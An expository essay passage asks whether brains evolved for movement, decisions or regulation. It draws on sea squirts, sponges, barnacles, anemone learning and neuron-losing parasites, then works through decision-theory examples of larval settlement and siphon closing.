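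The adults in these experiments fed without their brains, but they may still need them in the sea, contrary to the popular story. The animals lived in aquariums with running seawater, and the responses they lost would matter more in the sea. Squirting clears material from the tentacles and helps to push out faeces, and Tolstenkov and colleagues list crabs, sea stars and sea urchins among the possible predators of settled sea squirts. The experiments don't show how long an animal without a ganglion would survive among these predators.

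The regrowth is weaker evidence that the brain is useful. *Ciona* can also regrow its oral siphon, so it may replace the ganglion through a general ability to repair its body. *Corella* has a brain with a similar role but does not fully regrow it.

### Does moving water count as movement?

Rogier Mars, in *The Fox, the Shrew, and You* (2026), accepts that the adult has a brain and argues that the sea squirt still supports his theory that the brain is "a foraging device", which evolved to help animals obtain rich food scattered across space and time. The adult stays in one place but moves water through its body. According to Mars, its brain controls how fast the water flows, and the animal takes in more when the water contains less food. The larva's brain and the adult's would then both control muscles so that enough food reaches the body.

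This reply makes the movement claim defensible if "movement" means muscle contraction. But it also removes the supposed contrast between larva and adult that made the sea squirt a persuasive example. If the sea squirt moves and has a brain at both stages, it is consistent with the movement claim but only weak evidence for it, like every other animal with muscles and a brain. Mars provides no support for the claim that only animals that travel need brains.

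His foraging theory also has trouble with the details. The larva never eats, so its swimming can help it get food only by taking it to a place where the adult will later feed, and it must also be able to survive and reproduce there. In the adult, the hairs on the gills drive the water, and in *Corella* they keep doing so after the brain is gone. The siphon muscles can restrict the flow, and the brain can stop it by stopping the hairs. Many of the best-documented responses interrupt feeding to deal with a poke or a large particle. Shrinking away from a crab is not part of foraging, though keeping debris out of a filter arguably is.

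A more direct test of Mars's view would be to thin out the food and see whether an animal without a ganglion still increases its intake. If it did, the adjustment would not need the brain. Otherwise, Mars would have good evidence that the adult brain helps the animal get food, even though the brain does not make the water flow.

### Decision, reflex or regulation

The adjustment that Mars describes is *regulation*, which means keeping a quantity near a suitable level. A float valve does this in a water tank by letting in more water as the level falls. Mackie and colleagues describe the crossed response and the squirt as *reflexes*, and traced them to pathways through the brain. Regulation and reflexes can still involve a decision in the minimal sense. Depending on what it senses, *Corella* can respond to a disturbance with a brief crossed response, which barely interrupts feeding, or with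 a squirt, which interrupts it for longer but clears the tentacles better.

The adult responds differently to touches of different strengths, and the evidence that the larva decides where to settle is also that it responds differently to different cues. If the larva's behavior counts as a decision, so does the adult's, even if the strength of the touch simply triggers one response or the other. A stricter definition might require an animal to compare the likely results of its options, but none of these experiments shows a larva or an adult doing that.

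The decision claim therefore fits the adult better than the travel version of the movement claim does. On the minimal definition, the adult still has decisions to make and still has a brain, as the decision claim would lead us to expect. This support is modest, because the definition is so broad that it would be hard to find an active animal that makes no decisions.

The adult gives much less support to the idea that intelligence exists to guide sequences of decisions. One of its actions can affect the next. In *Corella*, a crossed response sometimes sets off a squirt, probably because the sudden closing of the siphon shakes the animal's own vibration sensors. Recent experience may also matter. When Anselmi and colleagues tested siphon reflexes in *Botryllus* with jets of water, they left about a minute between jets so that the animals would not become less or more responsive. But an effect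 of one response on the next is not enough to show a good sequence of decisions. Researchers would need to show that an adult sea squirt acts in a way that benefits it only later, for example by keeping its siphons closed while food drifts past because earlier pokes have come in series.

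## Brains and movement compared across species

The sea squirt is a single case, but the claim about movement applies to brains in general. If animals have neurons in order to travel, living things that travel should have neurons and those that stay put should not. The table sorts some cases by life stage rather than species because many marine animals swim when young and settle later.

| | Neurons | No neurons |
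|---|---|---|
| **Moves from place to place** | Nearly all familiar animals; jellyfish; sea squirt larvae | Placozoans; sponge larvae; bacteria such as *E. coli* |
| **Stays in one place** | Sea anemones; adult barnacles, oysters and sea squirts | Adult sponges; plants |

Llinás contrasts moving animals with plants, which covers only the top left and bottom right boxes. The other two boxes also contain examples, and those examples test his claim.

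Some plant tissues conduct electrical signals, so how plants fit into this comparison depends on what counts as a neuron. In *An option space for early neural evolution*, Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith (2015) define a neuron as an electrically excitable cell that influences other cells through electrical or secreted signals and has specialised projections, such as axons. The requirement for projections excludes the plant tissues, but Jékely and colleagues still expect borderline cases.

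### Travelling without neurons

*E. coli* follows a chemical gradient by swimming and sensing what changes as it goes, but animals make better test cases because a single-celled bacterium could not contain a neuron however it lived. Placozoans are disc-shaped marine animals about a millimetre across, with no neurons and no true muscle. They glide over surfaces on tiny beating hairs called cilia. Cells around the edge of the disc each hold a crystal that shifts when the animal tilts. Placozoans that lack these cells can't climb a slope, according to *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021).

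Sponges are a bigger problem for the sea squirt argument, because they go through much the same stages of life as a sea squirt without ever having a neuron. Some sponge larvae swim with cilia and steer by light, using cells that both detect light and move their own rudder-like cilia. Larvae sense the chemistry of a surface before settling on it, and in one study they preferred holes about their own size. After settling, the larva turns into an adult that filters seawater.

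The claim about decisions faces the same difficulty. A sponge larva has no neurons, but on the minimal definition it makes a decision when it settles on one surface and not another. Neurons may well help an animal to steer or choose, but it can do some of both without them.

### Staying put with neurons

Barnacles are crustaceans, but their life history is similar to that of sea squirts. *Genomic Adaptations to an Endoparasitic Lifestyle* describes how the last larval stage swims fast and walks on a pair of modified antennules to test whether a surface is suitable. The adult never leaves the place where the larva settled, and in most species it combs food from the water with six pairs of modified limbs. Adult barnacles and adult oysters both have ganglia.

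Sea anemones mostly stay in one place, though some can creep slowly, and their neurons form a diffuse net with no central cluster. They are therefore evidence against Llinás's claim that only active movers have nervous systems, but not against Wolpert's claim about brains, because they have no brain. Barnacles, oysters and adult sea squirts are counterexamples to any claim that only animals that travel need brains.

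Neurons occur together with muscle much more consistently than with travel. Jékely and colleagues write in their 2015 paper that all organisms with nervous systems have muscle, and vice versa, with one exception among parasites. They define muscle as an area of contractile cells with highly organised filaments of the proteins actin and myosin. Sponges and placozoans have no muscle, though both can contract. The organisms in the table that travel without neurons use cilia or, in the case of bacteria, flagella. The sessile animals with neurons all have muscles, which move an anemone's tentacles, a barnacle's limbs and an oyster's shell.

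In sea anemones and their relatives, muscle becomes more important after the animal settles. The larva swims with cilia, and the adult uses muscle to move its tentacles and push food through its gut. This fits the muscle version of the movement claim but not the travel version.

### What a sea anemone can learn

Neurons in a sessile animal can do more than simple work such as pulling in a tentacle after a poke, so a defender of the travel version can't dismiss them on that ground. The starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*, combines chemical and touch signals before it stings. Each of its stinging capsules can fire only once, so it wastes one if it stings a passing grain of sand. *Molecular tuning of sea anemone stinging* describes how it avoids this. At rest, the calcium channels that trigger the sting are mostly inactive, and an ordinary touch has little effect. When sensory neurons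 detect chemicals from prey, they send a signal that makes the channels available again, and a touch can then fire the capsule.

Until recently, it was doubtful whether anemones could also learn to associate one event with another. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) cites a single positive report, which later work had failed to replicate. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tested the question again using light and electric shocks. A shock of about 6 volts near the mouth makes the animal retract, while light alone usually does not. Over 50 minutes, they gave one group 20 light pulses, each paired with a shock. A second group received the same number of lights and shocks at separate times, a third only the lights and a fourth only the shocks.

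Ten minutes after training, the researchers turned on the light alone for one minute and filmed the animals. They counted retractions without knowing which group they were watching. With 36 animals in each group, 72% of those trained with light and shock together (the paired group) retracted, compared with 30% of those that received them separately (the unpaired group). The figures were 11% after light only, 8% after shocks only and 19% before any training. In a larger test, software tracked 84 paired and 82 unpaired animals, and counted a retraction only when an animal shortened by more than a tenth of its body length. By this stricter measure, 49% of the paired group and 24% of the unpaired group retracted.

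Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002), but the calculations treat every animal as independent. The researchers trained and tested 10 or 18 animals together in a dish, so anything unusual about one dish could have affected every animal in it. The larger test pooled five separate experiments, so a single unusual dish is less likely to explain its result. The researchers tested memory only ten minutes after training, so we don't know how long it lasts.

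The anemones learned to associate light with a shock. During training they received shocks however they behaved, so they did not learn what to do about it. Even so, when an anemone, which has no brain, retracts at the light alone, it is doing something like the prediction that Llinás calls the ultimate function of the brain.

### Parasites that lost their neurons

Some parasites have no neurons, although their ancestors did. These losses can help show why other animals keep a nervous system. The parasites may have lost their neurons because they no longer needed to move, or because the inside of a host is so uniform that neurons were no longer much use.

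Myxozoans are microscopic parasites that typically alternate between fish and invertebrate hosts. Biologists long classed them as protists, but Nesnidal, Helmkampf and colleagues (2013), in *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*, used genome sequences to place them among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones. Their ancestors therefore almost certainly had nerve nets.

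One myxozoan, *Buddenbrockia*, is a worm up to 3 mm long that lives inside bryozoans, which are small colonial animals. Gruhl and Okamura (2012), in *Development and myogenesis of the vermiform Buddenbrockia (Myxozoa)*, followed its development under the microscope. It has no apparent nervous system, but it has four blocks of muscle along its body, makes vigorous spiralling movements and can leave its host through a pore. An earlier biologist proposed that rows of cells between the muscle blocks might be neurons. Gruhl and Okamura think these cells probably have a mechanical function but can't completely rule out a neuronal one.

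If they are right about those cells, a loss of movement can't explain the loss of neurons in *Buddenbrockia*, because the worm still moves. Many other myxozoans lack muscle cells as well as neurons, according to *Diversity of Cnidarian Muscles*. Gruhl and Okamura think *Buddenbrockia* kept its muscle from a free-living ancestor. If so, the simplest history is that early myxozoans lost their nerves and some of their descendants later lost their muscles. The sea squirt follows the opposite order, losing its brain after it stops moving. Different branches of myxozoans may instead have lost their nerves separately.

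Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, searched for traces of a nervous system in the genes of *Myxobolus honghuensis*, a parasite of carp. They found five of 11 genes associated with the receiving side of a synapse and one of eight associated with neurotransmitters, and suggest that the animal might have a miniature nervous system. These genes are weak evidence for one, because cells other than neurons also use some of them, including the gene for the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. Guo and colleagues also note that some parasitic insects have become extremely small but kept their nervous systems, so small size can't fully explain the loss of a nervous system.

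The uniform environment is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Myxozoans are inactive spores between hosts and are active only inside another animal, where food is all around them. But they still have to reach particular tissues and evade the host's immune system, so their surroundings are not entirely uniform. Tapeworms also live inside hosts and absorb food through their skin, yet they have kept both nerves and muscles.

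According to gene comparisons by Zverkov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2019) in *Dicyemida and Orthonectida*, two other groups of tiny parasites simplified independently of each other. Adult dicyemids live in the kidneys of octopuses and their relatives, and have only about 40 body cells, none recognisable as nerve, muscle or sensory cells. Orthonectids spend part of their lives inside an invertebrate as a mass of cytoplasm with many nuclei. This mass produces short-lived swimming animals that have both muscles and neurons and leave the host to reproduce. *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida* reports that the swimmers' neurons are concentrated in one ganglion, where researchers have so far clearly identified only three pairs.

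Orthonectids fit the popular sea squirt story better than sea squirts do, because their swimming stage has a brain and the stage that stays in the host has none. But the swimming stage also has to cope with open water and reproduce there. Since it both travels and faces a more varied environment, we can't tell from orthonectids which of the two makes the neurons worth having.

Some barnacles are parasites that grow through the body of a crab or other crustacean as a network of rootlets. The adult develops from a few cells that the larva injects into the host, and *Specialized structures on the border between rhizocephalan parasites* reports that it inherits no larval organs. *From head to rootlet* adds that these parasites have lost all normal organ systems, which doesn't rule out some reduced nervous tissue. Filter-feeding barnacles are just as sessile but have kept their ganglia, so movement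 can't explain the difference between the two groups' nervous systems.

The evidence from parasites suggests that life inside a host makes neurons less worth keeping, whether or not the parasite moves. It doesn't show which part of that life matters most, because parasites often have uniform surroundings, small bodies and food they can absorb directly, all at once.

### What a fair comparison must control for

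It is better to count evolutionary changes, such as each time a lineage stopped travelling as an adult or lost its neurons, than to count species. Counting species would be misleading because related species inherit their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so a thousand species of sea anemone are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. Barnacles descend from free-moving crustaceans and oysters from free-moving molluscs, and both kept a central nervous system after they settled. Sea squirts may be a third example, although how their ancestors lived is less certain. The clearest losses of neurons are all in parasites.

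*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* presents evidence that comb jellies, which have neurons and muscles, branched off before sponges did. If so, either neurons evolved twice, or they evolved once and both sponges and placozoans later lost them. Loss in sponges would provide a missing example for the claim that links neurons to movement, a sessile animal that lost its neurons without becoming a parasite. But sponge larvae still swim, and placozoans would have lost their neurons while continuing to move around. Either way, one or two origins are too few to establish that neurons evolve when animals begin to move.

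The travellers in the table that lack neurons are all small. An animal can coordinate its body without specialised cells if each cell responds to its neighbours, but *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* notes that this tends to be slow and to work only over short distances. A large animal that travels may therefore need neurons because it is large. To separate the effect of size from that of travel, researchers would need to compare travelling and sessile animals of similar size.

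How fast an animal has to react depends partly on how it feeds. An anemone that catches prey has to react faster than an animal that absorbs food from its host. Adult sponges and sea squirts are easier to compare because both are filter feeders that stay in one place. When waste clogs its canals, the freshwater sponge *Ephydatia muelleri* expels it with a wave of contraction that is slow compared with muscle contraction. A sea squirt can clear its tentacles with a quick squirt. The comparison suggests that neurons and muscle together allow faster responses, but it can't separate their effects.

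The presence or absence of neurons is also a crude measure. A defender of the movement claim could argue that travelling animals have more neurons than sessile relatives of the same size. This is plausible, but the table can't show whether it is true. Testing it would require neuron counts from many pairs of related animals, matched for size and diet, in which one travels and the other does not.

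### What the first nervous systems may have done

Biologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what neurons originally did for animals. They predict different patterns in the table.

One long-standing view is that nervous systems turn sensation into action. G. H. Parker proposed in 1919 that muscles and other moving parts came first, and that neurons then connected them to specialised sensors. Gáspár Jékely later applied this idea to small swimming animals. If every cell that steers a sponge larva needs its own light sensor, the larva needs many sensors. With neurons, a few sensors could control all the cilia. In the larva of the marine worm *Platynereis*, a single giant neuron can stop all the cilia at once.

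On this view, neurons should be most useful to animals that steer, and very small animals might manage without them. Sessile animals could use neurons too, since an anemone, for example, has to react to prey. But this view doesn't explain why neurons are so closely associated with muscle, because an animal that moves only with cilia would also benefit from having fewer sensors.

Chris Pantin objected in the 1950s that Parker had taken working muscles for granted. Neighbouring cilia synchronise by themselves because each one moves the water around the next. Muscle cells don't, and an animal can move its body usefully only if large areas of muscle contract in the right pattern. Keijzer (2015), in *Moving and sensing without input and output*, discusses a modern version of this argument called the skin brain thesis. It proposes that early nervous systems coordinated sheets of contractile tissue,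 and that the ability to sense surfaces developed from that coordination.

This account predicts neurons wherever there is muscle, whether or not the animal travels. It fits the table best, and it also fits the adult sea squirt *Corella*, whose brain coordinates its muscles but is not needed for the cilia on its gills to beat. *Buddenbrockia* is the hardest case, because this worm has muscles and appears to coordinate them without neurons. Its four simple blocks of muscle may need little coordination, but researchers would still have to show how the worm coordinates them.

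Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer extended this approach in a 2021 paper by asking how an animal senses the effects of its own actions, which biologists call *reafference*. A swimmer that tilts itself changes what its gravity sensors detect. A filter feeder attached to one spot makes a current, and a change in that current can mean that its filter is clogged or something is approaching. Acting and sensing are connected in both animals, but travel usually makes the connection more complicated.

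Some cnidarians have both a sessile form, the polyp, and a swimming form, the medusa. Medusae have more elaborate senses than polyps, including gravity sensors and sometimes good eyes, and their behaviour needs more coordination. This supports the claim that travel favours a more elaborate nervous system, but not the stronger claim that only animals that travel need a nervous system.

Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), and Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020), argue instead that a brain's central task is to regulate the body, preferably by preparing for its needs before they become urgent. On this view, movement matters because it helps keep the body supplied. If early nervous systems had the same task, we would expect sessile animals with complicated bodies to have neurons, and parasites whose hosts do much of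 the regulating to lose them.

The table is consistent with both predictions, and there is other evidence that neurons regulate the body. In flies, nerve cells that release insulin-like hormones help control blood sugar. But placozoans also have an insulin-like hormone, and plants regulate themselves too, so regulation doesn't require neurons. This account also doesn't explain why neurons and muscle go together, unless muscle is what makes a body hard to regulate.

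Peter Godfrey-Smith instead argued in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity. Applied to neurons, this idea would explain why animals on a changeable shore keep them and some parasites in a stable host lose them. Adult sponges and plants are hard to explain this way, because they live in changing surroundings without neurons. But his thesis is about cognition, and he could say that their flexible responses are simple forms of it or closely related to it.

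*The animal sensorimotor organization* also objects that Godfrey-Smith's thesis has so far left out how collections of cells became active animals. Many lineages became multicellular, but most never produced anything like a free-moving animal. An account of how animals deal with a complex environment assumes a body that can act as a unit. Godfrey-Smith's later work with Jékely and Keijzer addresses this gap.

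In the 2015 paper, the three of them argue against choosing a single account. They distinguish three things that nervous systems control: behaviour, the body's internal processes and development. In each case, neurons can either respond to the environment or coordinate parts of the body, which makes six roles. They find simple forms of all six in animals without neurons. They conclude that more than one role probably mattered, and that all six may have evolved together from the beginning.

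This argument is not decisive. If nerveless animals already performed all six tasks, the tasks were probably important to early animals. But it doesn't follow that each task helped produce the first neurons, since the animals could already do all of them to some extent without neurons. Neurons might have evolved because they improved one task, and taken over the other five later.

*Is Empiricism Empirically False?* describes a proposal by Detlev Arendt and colleagues that the brain formed when two centres merged, one controlling the body's general physiology and the other controlling locomotion and the movements used in feeding. If they are right, the brain has controlled both physiology and movement from the start, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them it is "really" for.

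### Origin, present function and use

"What are brains for?" can mean why brains first evolved, why natural selection keeps them now, or what animals can do with them. These questions can have different answers. Feathers, for example, appeared in dinosaurs that couldn't fly, perhaps because they kept the animals warm. In most living birds, selection keeps them partly because they make flight possible. People have also used feathers as pens, but that doesn't explain why feathers evolved or why selection keeps them.

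The table is mostly evidence about why animals keep their nervous systems. Barnacles suggest that a nervous system can remain worth the energy it uses after an animal stops travelling, and *Buddenbrockia* suggests that animals can lose theirs and still move. Neither observation explains why neurons evolved, so Jékely's idea that they first helped a small larva to swim could be right even though many sessile animals now depend on them.

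We can't determine how nervous systems originated just by finding living animals that look primitive, because those animals have been evolving for as long as we have. The jellyfish *Aglantha* has two giant axons for escaping quickly, and its nervous system must have changed extensively to accommodate them, even though its nerve net and electrically conducting skin may look like remnants of an early stage in nervous system evolution.

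Botton-Amiot and colleagues showed that the sea anemone *Nematostella* can learn to connect a light with an electric shock, a pairing its ancestors never faced. Selection may have favoured a general ability to learn such connections, or the ability may be a side effect of something else that neurons do. The results are compatible with either explanation.

Wolpert's claim that brains have a single purpose seems to be about present function, but he supports it partly with a story about evolution. Llinás writes more directly about the brain's origin, but the sea squirt's life cycle is evidence about what one species does now.

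## What decision theory says about when a brain is worth having

Filter-feeding barnacles stay in one place but have kept their ganglia, while the parasitic worm *Buddenbrockia* still moves but appears to have lost its neurons. Whether a nervous system is worth the energy it uses must therefore depend partly on something other than whether the animal moves around. One candidate, from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), is how much an animal gains by using information to choose between actions. A brain may do other things too, but using it to guide choices is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the energy required.

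### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing after a signal than by choosing without it. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, meaning how good its outcome is for the agent. Let E stand for an expected value, which is an average weighted by probability, and let P(e) be the probability of receiving signal e. Then:

value of information = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

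The first term is the average utility, over all possible signals, of choosing the best action after each one. The second term is the utility of the best single action chosen without a signal. For an animal, utility can stand for the expected number of surviving offspring.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) quotes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town, where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose the chance of fine weather is 0.6, the trip gains him 10 if it is fine and loses him 5 if it rains, and staying at home is worth 0. Without a forecast he should go, because he can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. With a perfect forecast he would go only if it was going to be fine and could expect 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the forecast is worth 2. If he had promised a client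 to go whatever the weather, even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing to him.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal chooser.

1. Without the signal, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Call it A.
2. With the signal, the agent could still pick A every time. Averaged over all the signals, this would give the same expected utility as before.
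3. After each signal, however, the agent picks whatever is then best, which is at least as good as A.
4. So the average result with the signal is at least as good as the result without it.

The information is worth something unless A remains the best action after every possible signal, in which case the two results are equal. Its value is never negative, because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

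Frank Ramsey proved this before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a short note published in 1990, sixty years after his death. Torsell adds that Leonard Savage proved it independently in 1954, and that Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains a closely related argument about repeated bets.

The theorem applies only to an agent that has definite probabilities, updates them correctly and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Observing must not itself lower the agent's utility or change what the actions would achieve. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as an agent who can say only that the chance of danger is somewhere between 5% and 30%. Real animals can also misuse a signal. For example, a sea squirt that stopped feeding whenever a grain of sand passed might do worse than one that sensed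 nothing.

Brains and sense organs use energy. If a brain's only job is to guide choices, it is worth having when the value of the information it uses outweighs the energy it takes. Information has no value to an animal with no choices left, so such a brain would waste energy. To that extent, Brunskill's suggestion, "no more decisions, no need for brain?", is sound. But even when choices remain, the brain is worth having only if a signal can change which action is best and the gain outweighs the energy used.

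### Adding up a sequence of choices

The formula above covers a single choice. When one choice affects the next, we need to specify four more things. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, and the *actions* are what it can do in each one. The *rewards* are the immediate gains or losses from its actions. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

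The state has to include everything relevant to what happens next, so that the future is "independent of past given present" (Brunskill's slides). For a larva with limited reserves, the state includes both the site it has reached and how much longer it can search.

The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the best policy:

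V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

In the equation, the value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of where that action is likely to lead. Because each state's value depends on the values of later states, we can calculate them by starting at the last step, if the problem has one, and working backwards.

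### The larva's choice

Suppose a larva visits one site at a time. Each site is worth 2, 5 or 10 future offspring, with equal probability. The larva can settle, which ends the search, or move on. If it moves on, it has a 0.8 chance of surviving to reach another random site. Its yolk lasts for three visits at most. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. No discount factor is needed, because the risk of death already makes later sites count for less.

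A larva that can't tell good sites from bad should settle at the first one. The next site would be no better on average, and the larva might die on the way. If sites are equally likely to be worth 2, 5 or 10, the larva can expect a value of (2 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.67.

Now suppose the larva can tell the sites apart. If it reaches a third site, it should settle there whatever the quality, since even a poor site is better than dying unsettled. Reaching the third visit is worth the average site value, 5.67. At the second visit, moving on is worth 0.8 × 5.67 = 4.53, so the larva should reject a site worth 2 and accept one worth 5 or 10. This makes the second visit worth (4.53 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 6.51. At the first visit, moving on is worth 0.8 × 6.51 = 5.21, slightly more than the 5 a fair site is worth, so the larva should accept only the best site.

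| Visit | Value of moving on | Sites to accept | Expected result on reaching this visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.21 | 10 only | 6.81 |
| Second | 4.53 | 5 or 10 | 6.51 |
| Third | None, as the yolk has run out | Any | 5.67 |

The ability to tell sites apart is worth 6.81 − 5.67 = 1.14 to this larva, an improvement of about a fifth. If the senses and neurons needed for this took away more than 1.14 in the same units, the larva would do better to settle blindly.

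All of this gain comes from looking beyond the present site. A larva that counted only the immediate reward would settle on the first site it found, because any site is better than none, and so would do no better than a blind larva. This is the most favourable example so far for the claim that intelligence is about sequences of decisions.

But the sequence is so simple that the larva would need very little intelligence to handle it. If it followed the fixed rule of never settling on a poor site, even at the last visit, it could expect 6.69, about nine-tenths of the possible gain, without counting its visits. Natural selection could build in either this rule or the slightly better falling standard, so the larva would not have to calculate anything.

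The benefit also depends on the surroundings. If the larva's chance of surviving between visits were 0.5, telling sites apart would be worth only 0.32. If that chance were below about 0.35, telling them apart would be worth nothing, because the larva should then take the first site it finds. The same is true if all the sites are nearly equal in quality.

The standard falls because the larva can make only three visits. Without that limit, and with the same 0.8 chance of survival each time, the larva should hold out for the best site as long as it lives, and its expected payoff would be 7.14. A constant risk of death makes an animal less choosy overall, but not increasingly so with age.

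### Do ageing larvae become less choosy?

Marine biologists have proposed since the 1950s that larvae become less choosy about where they settle as their reserves run out. This is called the desperate larva hypothesis. Marshall and Keough (2003) write in *Variation in the dispersal potential of non-feeding invertebrate larvae* that larvae that don't feed often become less choosy when their energy runs low. Tremblay reports in *Physiological condition of Balanus amphitrite cyprid larvae determines habitat selection success* that barnacle larvae with less stored fat were more likely to settle on poor sites in field experiments.

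In *Desperate larvae*, Elkin and Marshall (2007) used a more detailed model and got several of the same results as the simple calculation above. They found that becoming less choosy benefits a larva when many larvae die in the plankton, when reserves run down quickly or when sites differ little in quality, but not when larvae can feed or when sites differ greatly. In the three-visit example, if the two poorer kinds of site were worth nothing, the larva would never gain by accepting them.

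Larvae that feed are therefore a useful test, because they should have less reason to become less choosy as they age. Feeding larvae of the tube worm *Hydroides dianthus* stayed equally choosy as they aged, as expected. But when researchers starved them, they lost the ability to settle and did not become less choosy, which the hypothesis does not predict.

In *Desperate planktotrophs*, Meyer, Wheeler and colleagues tested eastern oysters, whose larvae also feed. They put groups of 40 to 50 larvae into small flasks and filmed them for five minutes. Some flasks held filtered seawater and others held water in which adult oysters had been living, which encourages larvae to settle. In the oyster water, most or all of the larvae stayed on the bottom at every age. In plain seawater, older larvae were more likely to stay on the bottom than younger ones, perhaps because they had become more willing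 to accept a bare plastic surface.

This age trend was statistically significant in one experiment (p = 0.013) but not in the other, and measures of exploratory swimming gave inconsistent results. The researchers fed the larvae every day, so a shortage of food is unlikely to explain the trend. Larvae may instead lose the ability to keep swimming, which would also limit their search. However, a larva that stays on the bottom for five minutes has not necessarily settled, and may just be tired.

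Larvae can also become choosier at first. *Ontogeny of settlement behaviours in response to Grammatophora marina diatom biofilms* reports that two- and three-day-old larvae of the worm *Platynereis* showed no preference between a bare surface and one coated with algae, but larvae clearly preferred the coated one from four days. Perhaps the younger larvae could not yet detect the difference or were not ready to settle. The three-visit calculation assumes a larva that can already tell surfaces apart and is ready to settle.

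Sea squirt larvae may not be very choosy about where they settle. Cahill, Atalah and colleagues (*Metamorphosis of the invasive ascidian Ciona savignyi*, 2016) found that larvae attached to every surface offered without an obvious preference, and note that biologists generally consider sea squirts among the least selective marine settlers. They tested only a few surfaces, in small containers where a larva that moved on could not get far. Other *Ciona* larvae do respond to chemicals when they settle. Still, real sea squirt larvae may gain much less from choosing than the larva in the calculation.

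These studies suggest that some larvae become less choosy when their time or energy is running out. They can't show that a larva compares its present site with its future prospects, because a direct link between its stored fat and its readiness to settle would produce the same behaviour.

### The adult's choice

A settled sea squirt can't choose its site again, but it can open or close its siphons. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the water is dangerous on one tide in ten. Opening gains the animal 1 on a safe tide and loses it 5 on a dangerous one, while staying closed is worth 0.

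Without a warning, the animal should always open, and can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per tide. With a perfect warning, it would open only when the water was safe, and could expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The warning is worth the difference, 0.5 per tide. A brain that supplied it would be worth having if it used less than that, even though the animal never moved from its rock.

An imperfect warning can still be useful. The animal should open when the chance of danger is below one in six and close when it is higher. Suppose an alarm goes off on 80% of dangerous tides and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 47%, so the animal should close. If it follows the alarm, it can expect an average of 0.71 per tide, which is 0.31 more than it would get without the alarm.

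Now suppose a worse alarm goes off on 50% of dangerous tides and 30% of safe ones. When it goes off, the chance of danger rises from 10% to about 16%, which is still below one in six, so the animal should open anyway. The alarm carries information about danger, but it is worth nothing because it never changes the best action.

The value of a warning also depends on how common danger is. If the water were always safe or always dangerous, even a perfect warning would be worthless. A perfect warning is worth most, 0.83 per tide, when the chance of danger is one in six, the point at which an animal without the warning would do equally well by opening or closing. This may partly explain why some parasites that live inside a host could lose their neurons, if their surroundings vary too little to change the best action.

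### When the adult's choices become a sequence

So far each tide has been a separate problem. Opening today doesn't change the danger tomorrow or what the animal gains by opening then. The animal can do as well as possible by making the best choice on each tide and forgetting the last one. Brunskill's slides use the term *bandits* for problems in which actions don't affect what comes next, and distinguish them from problems in which actions do.

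Hunger makes the choice at one tide matter at the next. Suppose an animal that stays closed for one tide becomes hungry, and one that stays closed for two tides in a row starves, which counts as a loss of 10. Opening always feeds it, even in danger. Suppose also that there are only two tides and that the animal gets a perfect warning on the second.

If the animal arrives at the second tide well fed, it can open when the water is safe and close when it isn't, so the second tide is worth 0.9. If it arrives hungry, it has to open even in danger, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. The second tide is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is 0.5 less than if it had arrived well fed.

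On the first tide, the animal is well fed but detects something ambiguous, and the chance of danger is 20%. Opening is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on this tide alone, so an animal that treated each tide separately would close. But if it opens, it will also start the next tide well fed, which brings the total to −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. Closing gives only 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the animal should open. Looking one tide ahead raises the highest chance of danger it should accept from one in six to one in four.

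Learning can also turn separate choices into a sequence. If an adult sea squirt had to find out how dangerous its site was by opening its siphons and seeing what happened, each choice would affect what it knew when it made the next.

Researchers could test the effect of hunger by feeding some adults well, underfeeding others and comparing how soon they reopen their siphons after the same disturbance. If the hungry ones reopened sooner, that would show that earlier feeding affects later choices. The animal would not need to look ahead to do this, since a simple chemical signal of hunger could make its siphons harder to close.

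### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Solving the Bellman equation requires the transition probabilities, but a larva that follows inherited rules does not need to know those probabilities. So it is unclear whether an agent that makes good sequences of decisions must have a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

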